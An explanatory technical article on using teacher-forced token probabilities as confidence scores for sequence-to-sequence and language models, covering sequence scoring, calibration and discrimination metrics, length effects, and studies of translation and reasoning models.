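# Teacher-forced token probabilities as a measure of confidence in sequence-to-sequence models

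## What teacher forcing measures

A sequence-to-sequence model maps an input sequence to an output sequence, producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The standard example is machine translation, such as from English to French, and others include summarisation, speech recognition and question answering. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. Teacher forcing is a technique for training these models, but engineers can also use it to compute these probabilities quickly for an existing text. Because the probabilities take very little computation and look like degrees of certainty, engineers use them as a confidence score. For example, they send translations made of high-probability tokens straight to the reader and those with several low-probability tokens to a human checker.

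### How a model gives a sentence a probability

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translator out of two neural networks. The encoder turns the English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers. The decoder starts from that list and writes the French sentence token by token, using the previous tokens at each step. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a similar pair of networks. Newer designs, especially the transformer, give the decoder access to every position of the input instead of one summary, but the decoder still produces each token based on the ones before it.

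The decoder chooses from a fixed vocabulary. For Sutskever and colleagues it held 80,000 French words, and a marker for "unknown" stood in for everything else. At each step the decoder computes a raw score $z_j$ for every entry $j$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax exponentiates each token's raw score, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Raising one token's raw score therefore lowers the probability of every other token, even one that would be an equally good choice.

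The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for an input $x$ follows from the chain rule of probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This step is exact because the chain rule holds for any distribution; the model supplies the factors. The last factor is the probability of an end-of-sentence marker, which counts as a token and lets the model define a single distribution over outputs of every length.

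For example, a model scoring "Ils regardent." as a translation of "They are watching." might give "Ils" a probability of 0.6, "regardent" after it 0.5, the full stop 0.9 and the end marker 0.99 (these figures are invented). The product is 0.27. In practice, people add the natural logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. The sum here is −1.32.

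### From training method to measuring instrument

During training, the correct output is known in advance, and teacher forcing feeds the decoder the correct previous token at each step instead of the model's own prediction. In the worked example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the decoder's input is a start marker followed by "Ils", "regardent" and the full stop. Its targets are "Ils", "regardent", the full stop and an end marker, which is the same sequence shifted by one place. Even if the model would have opened with "Elles", the second step gets "Ils". *Professor Forcing* (2016) credits the term to Williams and Zipser, who wrote in 1989 about recurrent networks, the family of models that came before transformers.

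Training then adjusts the model's weights to maximize the sum of log-probabilities of the correct tokens. Because the whole correct text is available, a transformer processes all positions in one parallel pass, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier positions. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call this the implicit standard for today's large language models. Free-running generation can't process all positions in parallel, because each step depends on tokens the model has just produced. The difference between the two regimes is called exposure bias.

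Scoring a text is the same computation without the weight update. Cho and colleagues already pointed out that a trained encoder–decoder has two uses, generating an output for an input or scoring a pair that someone else supplies. Most current language models have no separate encoder and treat input and output as one long sequence, but the scoring carries over. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the evaluation library lm-eval, sets the procedure out in four steps:

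1. Join the input and the text to score, and drop the text's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting.
2. Run the model once on the result. This yields a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry. Keep only the rows that predict the text.
3. Convert each row to log-probabilities with the softmax.
4. In each row, pick out the entry for the token that really came next, and add these entries up.

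That takes one call to the model, however long the text. If every token of the text has the highest value in its row of the table, greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, would have produced the same text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls teacher forcing "forced decoding". It measures confidence by appending "So, the answer is" to a chain of reasoning and reading off the probability of each answer option.

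The procedure has two practical problems. Tokenizing the input and the text separately can produce different tokens from tokenizing the joined string, and the score is then for a token sequence unlike those in the model's training data. Many commercial services also return the text but withhold or limit the log-probabilities.

### Whose text the model scores

The arithmetic is identical for any text, but the meaning of the result depends on who wrote it.

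When the scored text is a reference, a human-written output used as the standard of correctness, the score measures how expected the reference was under the model. Averaging the log-probabilities over all tokens in a test set, then negating and exponentiating the result, gives perplexity, which is commonly used to compare language models. This calculation doesn't use the model's own output. A model may give "Ils regardent." a low probability and produce "Elles regardent.", which is equally good French for "They are watching." It may also give every reference token a probability of 0.45 and still generate something wrong, because an incorrect token had a probability of 0.5 at the first step. Teacher forcing hides that kind of failure because it supplies the correct first token, so the second step is not conditioned on the mistake. The score describes the output directly only when every reference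 token is the most probable one at its step, because greedy decoding would then produce the reference.

Teacher forcing can also score text produced by another system. Sutskever and colleagues took the 1,000 best candidate translations per sentence from an older phrase-based translator, computed the log-probability of each with their own network, and averaged it equally with the older system's score. Choosing by the combined score raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with references over a test set, from 33.3 to 36.5 when they used an ensemble of five networks, so the probabilities carried information about translation quality. Perfect selection from the same lists would have reached about 45, so much of the possible improvement remained.

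Benchmarks for language models still use teacher-forced probabilities to compare candidate answers. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to score a multiple-choice question, which takes the option with the highest log-likelihood given the question as the model's answer. Raw sums can favour short options, because every extra token lowers the total. In the grammar tests that *TokEval* (2026) covers, the model gets a point when the acceptable sentence of a pair has a higher total than the unacceptable one, even if the two differ in token count. All of these scores only compare the available candidates, so the highest-scoring one may still be poor.

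The remaining case, which matters most for confidence, is scoring the model's own output. The prefix then consists of tokens the model generated, so teacher forcing gives the same conditional probabilities the model computed during generation. A second pass is useful only if those probabilities weren't saved. They tend to be high because the decoding procedure chose tokens for being probable, so comparing them with the score of a human reference is weak evidence of which text is better.

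Teacher-forced probabilities can differ from those computed during generation. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a model write its answers in a fixed format that the software enforced during decoding. Such a constraint rules out some tokens and shares their probability among the rest, so a teacher-forced pass without the constraint can give different values. Rounding can also cause differences. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the software that generates text with the software that recomputes probabilities for training, using identical weights and tokens. For an ordinary model, the differences were about the size of rounding error. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference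 can change which sub-networks are used, and this gave occasional tokens sharply different probabilities. A given disturbance also shifts the probabilities of low-confidence tokens far more, in proportion, than those of near-certain ones. These shifts probably matter little for a score averaged over a sentence, but they can have more effect on a score that depends on the single least probable token.

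### What would make it a good confidence score

*Confidence over Time* (2026) defines confidence as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that a response is correct, and lists the joint probability $p(y \mid x)$ as a common baseline for it. But the joint probability is the probability the model assigns to one exact string. "Ils regardent." gets 0.27, though it is a perfectly good translation. Alves and Vermeersch state that nothing a model computes while generating is the probability that the whole answer is right. Two separate tests can check whether a token-based number can stand in for that probability.

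The test for calibration compares stated confidence with the share of predictions that turn out correct. Among all outputs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. A single output is either right or wrong, so calibration is a property of groups. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, defines it by sorting $N$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence:

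$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|b_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(b_m) - \text{conf}(b_m) \bigr|$$

Here $|b_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(b_m)$ is the fraction that are correct, and $\text{conf}(b_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a system translates ten sentences. It gets four right out of five with a confidence of 0.9, and one right out of five with a confidence of 0.5. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.1 and 0.3, each bin holds half the sentences, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. The result depends on where the bin edges fall, because an overconfident group and an underconfident one can cancel out inside a wide bin.

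Discrimination is how well a score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of the score's scale. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When quality is graded rather than simply correct or incorrect, researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of score and quality divided by the product of their standard deviations and ranges from −1 to 1.

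The ten translations have an AUROC of 0.8. If all ten were given a confidence of 0.5, the ECE would drop to zero because half of them are right, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because every translation would have the same score. Alves and Vermeersch found a milder form of this in 10,705 answers from a two-billion-parameter model. The confidence figures the model wrote alongside its answers had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a worse ECE, 0.11, but a much better AUROC, 0.80. Rescaling the scores afterwards with a simple increasing function brought every method's ECE to 0.020 or lower. Such a function can't improve the ranking, because it leaves the answers in the same order. Discrimination is therefore harder to get than calibration when deciding which individual outputs to trust.

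### Two reasons for a low probability

In the example where "Ils" has a probability of 0.6, "Elles" might well have another 0.35. The model would be right to split its probability, because English "they" has no gender. A model that has seen little medical text might produce the same split between two French names for a rare disease, only one of which is correct. The first split comes from the task and is called aleatoric uncertainty, while the second comes from the model's lack of knowledge and is called epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives several equally valid responses as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mostly on English working in a language with little data, where more data would help.

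The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the terms suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat it as a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and features. The distinction is even less clear for text. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that variety among outputs can reflect real differences in meaning rather than noise, and that asking the user a question can resolve an ambiguous input that theory would classify as irreducible. For sequence-to-sequence models, the more useful concept is intrinsic uncertainty, the spread that exists because several different outputs are correct for the same input.

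A token probability does not distinguish this spread from ignorance, since it is 0.6 in both examples. Gillis and Trappenberg make the equivalent point about entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction's probability is spread, which is high in either case. Someone with only one translation and its score has no group to average over and no label for what lowered the score.

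## From token margins to one score per sequence

Each step of a teacher-forced pass gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, including the given one. Researchers use the other tokens' probabilities to measure how close the alternatives were to the given token. Anyone deciding whether to trust a translation needs one score for the whole sequence, so the measurements from all the steps have to be combined, which always loses some information.

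### What each step provides

Write $p_t$ for the probability of the given token at step $t$, meaning the token that stands in the text. Write $r_t$ for the probability of its strongest rival, the most probable of all the other tokens. The token margin is the difference:

$$m_t = p_t - r_t$$

The margin is positive when the given token is the model's first choice and negative when the model prefers the rival. Suppose a model scores "I will begin" as the translation of a French sentence, with these invented probabilities:

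| Given token | Probability | Strongest rival | Margin | Top-two gap | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3.46 |
| will | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.08 |
| begin | 0.45 | 0.50 ("start") | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| end marker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.88 |

At the third step, the model gives "start" a slightly higher probability than the token in the text. Greedy decoding would have produced "I will start", so this text came from a person, another system, or a decoding method that sometimes picks less probable tokens.

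The margin adds most to the given token's probability when that probability is middling. The rival can have at most the probability that the given token leaves over, so the margin lies between $2p_t - 1$ and $p_t$. For a token at 0.95 that range is 0.90 to 0.95, so the margin adds almost nothing. For a token at 0.45 the range is −0.10 to 0.45. A rival at 0.50 gives a margin of −0.05, but if the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens, none above 0.05, the margin is at least 0.40 and the model clearly favoured the given token.

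The top-two gap is the probability of the most probable token minus that of the second most probable, $g_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$. It equals the margin whenever the given token is the model's first choice, as it always is in greedy output. For other text, the two can differ. The gap at the third step is 0.05, and would still be 0.05 if the text had "banana" there instead of "begin". Papers don't always distinguish the two. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses "margin" for the top-two gap.

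The log-odds compare the given token with its rival by a ratio instead of a difference:

$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{p_t}{r_t} = z_{y_t} - z_{v}$$

Here $z_{y_t}$ and $z_v$ are the raw scores of the given token and the rival. The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists the version for the top two tokens, which it calls the "logit margin", alongside the ordinary probability gap. Log-odds magnify differences between near-certain tokens. If the end marker's rival fell from 0.02 to 0.002, the margin would go from 0.95 to 0.97, but the log-odds would go from 3.9 to 6.2. A few very easy tokens can therefore outweigh a doubtful one in an average.

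Entropy covers the whole vocabulary instead of two tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same amount. In the example it is at least 0.86 at "begin" and at least 0.23 at "I"; the exact values depend on how the model spreads the small remaining probability. Like the top-two gap, entropy doesn't depend on which token is in the text. This matters little when a model scores its own greedy output, but it is a serious drawback for scoring a reference or another system's translation. Computing entropy exactly also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, use only the $K$ most probable tokens. They rescale those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy, divide it by $\ln K$ and subtract the result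 from 1, so that higher values mean more confidence.

### From steps to a sequence

With $T$ tokens in the text (four in the example), the common sequence scores are:

| Sequence score | Formula | "I will begin" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.33 |
| Mean log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −0.28 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.79 |
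| Mean margin | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t m_t$ | 0.63 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of the log-probabilities | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(\ln p_t - \overline{\ln p}\right)^2}$ | 0.31 |

One very improbable token pulls the product of the token probabilities close to zero, whatever the others are. The mean log-probability is the logarithm of this product, divided by the number of tokens. The geometric mean is the exponential of the mean log-probability and lies between 0 and 1, so both measures rank texts in the same order. Neither preserves the total log-probability, so a geometric mean of 0.76 could come from four tokens or four hundred.

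Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single bad token, by an amount that depends on the type of average. If forty tokens each have probability 0.95 and one drops to 0.001, the geometric mean falls from 0.95 to 0.80, while the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.93. The mean margin is about as insensitive as the arithmetic mean. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so changing one token's margin in forty can move the mean by at most 0.05.

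Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the geometric and arithmetic means over the whole response, using five language models on three sets of mathematical word problems. The geometric mean had the lower expected calibration error in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all five on the hardest set. They infer that occasional low-probability steps are evidence of a wrong answer. That may be right, but part of the advantage arises because the geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so for an overconfident model it is usually closer to the true accuracy. In all four exceptions, the model got more than 82% of the problems right, which leaves less overconfidence to correct.

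The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities is meant to capture variation that an average hides. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed it alongside the mean log-probability and the mean entropy, and tested all three against human ratings of translations. They point out that the word probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5, although the model behaved very differently in the two cases. This is true of the arithmetic mean, but the mean log-probability they use already separates these pairs, because their geometric means are 0.30 and 0.50. The mean log-probability can't separate 0.25 and 1 from 0.5 and 0.5, but the standard deviation can, since it is 0.69 for the first pair and zero for the second. The standard deviation would be a poor score by itself, because it is zero both for a text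 whose tokens all have probability 0.1 and for a text whose tokens all have probability 0.99.

The minimum scores a sequence by its weakest token alone. Bouchard and colleagues compared it with the averages on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five commercial models and counting an answer as correct if it passed the tests or matched the output of a reference query. The minimum probability had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. For Gemini 2.5 Pro writing Python, the minimum reached 0.76 and the geometric mean 0.58, while the mean top-two gap, at 0.55, was barely better than guessing. For GPT-4o on the same problems, the order was reversed, at 0.71 for the minimum, 0.73 for the geometric mean and 0.75 for the mean gap. The minimum probably suits code because one wrong token can break a program, while dozens of tokens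 dictated by syntax raise any average. Prose has fewer tokens that can ruin the whole text, so the result may not carry over to translation.

### The same numbers for a right word and a wrong one

If "I will begin" translates the French "Je vais commencer", both "begin" and "start" are correct. The low probability at the third step then comes from intrinsic uncertainty, and the negative margin flags a valid synonym.

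Now suppose the sentence was "Je serai titulaire", which a footballer uses to mean that he will be in the starting line-up. "I will start" is right and "I will begin" is a mistake. If the model assigned the same probabilities as before, every number in the two tables would stay the same, including the product (0.33), the geometric mean (0.76) and the mean margin (0.63), because the formulas use only the probabilities and not whether the rival translation is correct. A better model would probably give different probabilities for the two French sentences. When a model gives the same ones, changing the formula won't distinguish the two cases.

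### Longer outputs

The product penalises long texts, as it does long multiple-choice options. Four tokens at 0.95 have a product of 0.81, and forty have a product of 0.13, though the model was equally sure of each token. A system that accepted only outputs with a product above 0.5 would accept such a text at 13 tokens and reject it at 14. The geometric mean is 0.95 at any length, which is why researchers often prefer it.

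Dividing by length doesn't remove the effect of length in practice. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had an eight-billion-parameter language model translate, summarise and solve word problems, then fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. Uncertainty based on the product of token probabilities rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy, both averages over tokens, mostly fell, so longer outputs looked more certain. One likely reason is that later tokens have more context to narrow them down. For translation, the automatic quality metrics they checked were nearly flat across lengths, so neither trend reflected a change in translation quality.

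Their remedy is to subtract the trend. With $u(y)$ as the uncertainty score and $|y|$ as the number of tokens, they fit $\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta$ on a set of outputs and use the difference

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

as the corrected score. It shows whether an output is more or less uncertain than others of its length. For translation this requires no references. For summaries and word problems it removes too much, because length and quality are related there: longer solutions to word problems were wrong more often. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line, for quality against length, and put that part of the trend back, which does require references for the outputs used in fitting.

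Other work on mathematical reasoning confirms that length can be useful evidence. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing the log-likelihood by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions on three sets of problems, and that the token count alone was a competitive score. Bao and colleagues measured the difficulty of a problem as the share of other models that failed it. On two sets of competition problems, difficulty had rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.24 with the mean token entropy of a model's solution, and of 0.49 and 0.57 with the solution's length. The product of token probabilities may therefore do well on such tasks because it penalises long answers, which would be little evidence of how it would do on translation.

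The minimum depends on length too. If each token has an independent 2% chance of falling below some threshold, a ten-token text has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a hundred-token text has an 87% chance. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the effect of length on a method that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each solution by its lowest average. A small reasoning model wrote 16 solutions for each of 500 problems. On the competition problems, this score separated correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.59, while ranking solutions from shortest to longest reached 0.72. On the easier, grade-school problems, the two methods reached 0.63 and 0.64. After Mallappa removed the effect of length from the score, it did no better than chance on either set.

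Mallappa also followed single solutions as they grew, which rules out differences between solutions as the cause. As the scored portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74 on the competition problems. Shuffling the tokens reduced the fall to 0.15. Confidence drifts up and down over thousands of tokens, so averaging over even a long window doesn't remove the drift, and a longer solution has more chances to hit a low stretch. Minimums should therefore be compared only between outputs of similar length, or after subtracting the trend, as Vashurin and colleagues do.

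### Five million translations scored one by one

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, used a sequence score on individual examples to find which translation pairs a model can handle only if it has seen them in training. They used five million pairs, one million from English into each of German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. For each language they trained 40 transformers, each on a random half of the pairs, so about 20 models had seen any given pair and about 20 had not.

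Each model scored each reference by teacher forcing, and Dankers and colleagues took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They then averaged over a group of models $\Theta$:

$$\text{LL}(x, y, \Theta) = \frac{1}{|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \right)^{1/T}$$

A pair's training memorisation is the average over the models that trained on it, and its generalisation score is the average over the models that did not. Its counterfactual memorisation is the first minus the second. If a pair has high training memorisation and a low generalisation score, the models that trained on it memorised it.

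These measurements were stable across models, with counterfactual memorisation from one set of 20 models correlating at $r = 0.94$ with that from the other 20. The correlation fell to 0.84 when the researchers let the models translate freely with greedy decoding and used BLEU instead of probabilities. This is probably because one different word can change a translation's BLEU score abruptly, whereas the probability of a fixed reference changes smoothly from model to model. This stability is an advantage of teacher forcing for researchers who want a repeatable number for every pair in a corpus.

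Repeatability doesn't make the number a measure of correctness, however. Dankers and colleagues labelled 250 English–Dutch pairs by hand and looked at where each kind fell. They give these examples, with the score from models that had trained on the pair and from models that hadn't:

| English source | Dutch reference | Seen in training | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values." | Word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 |
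| "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change." | Leaves out the adventure | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| "There are periods and stages in the collective life of humanity." | Adds "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| "The last 2 years of my life has been one big lie." | Wrong: has "life" in place of "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| "I don't know how she did it, but she did it." | Correct, but freely worded | 0.23 | 0.14 |

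The last two rows show the "begin" and "start" problem in real data. One reference contains a mistake and the other is natural Dutch for "No idea how, but she did it", yet models that hadn't seen them gave each a score of 0.14. The reference that leaves out part of the source scored 0.22, higher than the faithful paraphrase. Across the 250 pairs, paraphrases and inaccurate translations had similar average positions, and the researchers call the differences between them subtle. Averaging over 20 models reduces the effect of any one training run, but it can't distinguish an error from a paraphrase when both lower the probability in the same way.

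The score mostly reflects how closely the reference follows the source. Word-for-word translations scored highest, and scores fell as the reference moved away from the English, whether or not the departure was justified. Rare words also lowered the score, since models that hadn't been trained on a pair gave much lower probabilities to references containing them. A low reference probability is therefore a reasonable way to pick out unusual pairs in a corpus for someone to inspect, but a poor reason to delete them.

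### The top-two gap on short answers

Alternative wordings are less of a problem when the answer is a number or a single word. A sum such as "64" has few synonyms, so a small margin at its tokens is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the answer itself.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used this to choose between answers from the same language model. Their method forces each of the ten most probable first tokens in turn and continues each one by greedy decoding, which gives ten responses. For each response they find the tokens that make up the final answer, $A$, and average the top-two gap over them:

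$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left( p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)} \right)$$

One test question asks for the price of 16 glasses at \$5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer is \$64. The greedy response was "\$60.00", with a gap of 0.029. The tenth response worked through the arithmetic and reached \$64, with a gap of 0.994. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, greedy decoding got 44% right. Choosing the response with the largest gap got 72%, choosing by log-probability per token got 51%, and choosing by total log-probability got 37%. The low score for total log-probability is consistent with the length effect, since a bare answer has fewer token probabilities to multiply than a worked solution.

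They also tried the probability of the top token without subtracting the runner-up, which did slightly worse. They rejected entropy as inaccurate because vocabularies are large and software often truncates them. So the choice of answer tokens seems to matter more here than the choice between probability and gap. The gap can also be low for a correct answer. For the question of whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, one response correctly gave "even" with a gap of 0.0, while another that first mentioned 1964 had a gap of 0.978.

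This method only needs the gap to be larger for better responses to the same question, and a gap of 0.994 doesn't mean a 99.4% chance of being right. Much of the method's success may come from detecting whether a response contains any reasoning. Wang and Zhou checked the 100 questions by hand and found that 88% of the responses with the largest gap contained reasoning.

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) has a model answer directly first, and tests the gap as one of four signals for when to run the question again with step-by-step reasoning. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rank ten responses by their gaps and train the model to prefer the highest-ranked ones, with no human labels. They justify the gap with a token at 0.6 whose runner-up is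 at 0.55, which is impossible because the two sum to more than 1, though 0.45 against 0.40 would make the same point. One trained model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54% to 59%, while its calibration error barely changed, from 42.9% to 41.9%. Another kept its accuracy of 97% on a set of school science questions, and its calibration error fell from 16% to 5%. A simpler training variant raised that error to 19%, so rewarding a model for its own confidence doesn't reliably improve calibration.

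Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, examined how much accuracy depends on finding the answer tokens. Wang and Zhou suggest finding them by taking the last number in the response, or by appending "So the answer is" and matching the continuation to the text. When Luo and colleagues computed the gap directly on such a continuation, accuracy on the arithmetic sets often fell back towards that of greedy decoding. Their method extends the idea to free-form answers. It multiplies the gap over the restated answer by a factor that favours longer reasoning, groups answers with similar meanings and adds up the scores within each group.

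With a seven-billion-parameter model, this method got 21.8% on GSM8K. Replacing the gap with raw scores lowered accuracy to 19.0%, and replacing it with entropy lowered it to 18.3%. Picking the single highest-scoring response, without grouping, got 15.3%. On a reading-comprehension set, the gap and the raw scores got nearly the same results, 54.6% and 54.5%, while picking a single response got 41.9%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from pooling several answers, and much less from the scoring formula.

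Answer-token probabilities are also a weaker measure of confidence when the model has reasoned at length, because the reasoning is part of the prefix. By the time the model reaches the answer, it has usually written something that implies it, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Ma and colleagues found this on their hardest problems, of which an eight-billion-parameter model solved 35%. The average probability of its answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.62, close to the 0.65 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 1. Averaging over the whole response lowered the error to 0.46, or 0.32 with the geometric mean, which is still far from calibrated.

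*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the same effect in models that answer questions about images. The researchers asked a model to reason and answer, then to do so again with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the context. The log-probability of the answer was clearly below zero in the first round and almost exactly zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1, in the second. On one set of image questions that were answered only once, predicted answers that the reasoning mentioned more often tended to have a higher probability, even when they were wrong.

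## Calibration on a given prefix and in generation

Reasoning models give their final answers a probability near 1 because their own text leads up to those answers. All generated text has a milder form of this problem. Next-token probabilities can be quite well calibrated when a person wrote the prefix. Researchers measure much larger calibration errors when the model wrote it, although part of the increase comes from how they decide which tokens are correct.

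### Six translation models on reference prefixes

Token probabilities are easiest to check against a reference. Under teacher forcing, the model's prediction at each position is the token it gives the highest probability. That probability is the confidence, and the prediction counts as correct if it matches the reference token.

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, ran this kind of test on six publicly available translation models, five recurrent networks and one transformer. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 2.9 percentage points for the transformer to 9.8 for a recurrent English–Vietnamese model. In that recurrent model's top confidence bin, the average confidence was 0.98 and the accuracy was 0.82. All five recurrent models were overconfident, while the transformer was slightly underconfident.

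The result surprised them because the test conditions match the training conditions, and the training objective is optimal when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. But that only holds for the training data. Wang's survey explains that a large network that already predicts its training examples correctly can keep improving the objective by pushing their probabilities towards 1, which makes it overconfident on new text.

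Their ECE is a weighted version that covers the whole vocabulary. They wanted this because translators usually generate text with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable prefixes at each step and extends all of them, so the runners-up matter too. With $N$ positions in the test set and $M$ bins, the weighted ECE is

$$\text{ECE}_w = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(s,v) \in b_m} p_{sv}\,(c_{sv} - p_{sv}) \right|$$

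Here $p_{sv}$ is the probability that the model gives vocabulary token $v$ at position $s$, and $c_{sv}$ is 1 if $v$ is the reference token there and 0 otherwise. Bin $b_m$ holds every pair of position and token whose probability falls in its range. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at each of 100 positions, and the reference has them 50, 10 and 40 times. The ordinary ECE is zero, because the top token is right half the time. The weighted ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15, because the other two probabilities are wrong. (Kumar and Sarawagi's own illustration contains a slip: its terms add up to 0.50, not the 0.42 they print, so the two distributions it compares get the same score.)

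The end-of-sequence marker was the worst-calibrated token. When the four-layer English–German recurrent model predicted it with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, only 60% of those predictions were correct. The recurrent models gave the marker too much probability, and the transformer gave it too little. Every complete output contains the marker, so its miscalibration affects any sequence score. An overconfident marker also makes a translation that stops too early seem more reliable than it is.

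Calibration was also usually worse at steps where the model's attention was spread out. Attention weights determine how much each input token contributes to the current step. In the English–Vietnamese model, the ECE was 13.0 at steps with widely spread attention and 9.0 at the others. The decoder averages the input using these weights, so its output probabilities don't show how spread out the weights were.

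### Correcting the probabilities after training

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. Engineers choose $T$ to maximize the log-probability of held-out references. One temperature can't repair an end marker that is much less reliable than other tokens, so Kumar and Sarawagi let the temperature vary with the spread of the attention and the token's own log-probability. They also lower the end marker's score when the model has attended to only a small part of the input:

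$$l'_{t,\text{end}} = l_{t,\text{end}} + \ln \sigma\bigl(w_1 (c_t - w_2)\bigr)$$

The coverage $c_t$ is the fraction of input tokens whose total attention weight so far exceeds 0.35, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned. When the decoder is only halfway through the source, the logarithm is strongly negative, which makes stopping less probable.

They then checked calibration on whole translations. For each output, they drew 100 translations from the model's distribution and averaged the output's BLEU against them. This average is the expected BLEU, the score the output would get if the model's distribution were right. They grouped outputs by expected BLEU and compared each group's average expected BLEU with its actual BLEU against the references.

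| Model | Original ECE | ECE, one temperature | ECE, variable temperature | BLEU gap before | BLEU gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, recurrent | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| English–German, recurrent, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| English–German, recurrent, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| German–English, recurrent (GNMT) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
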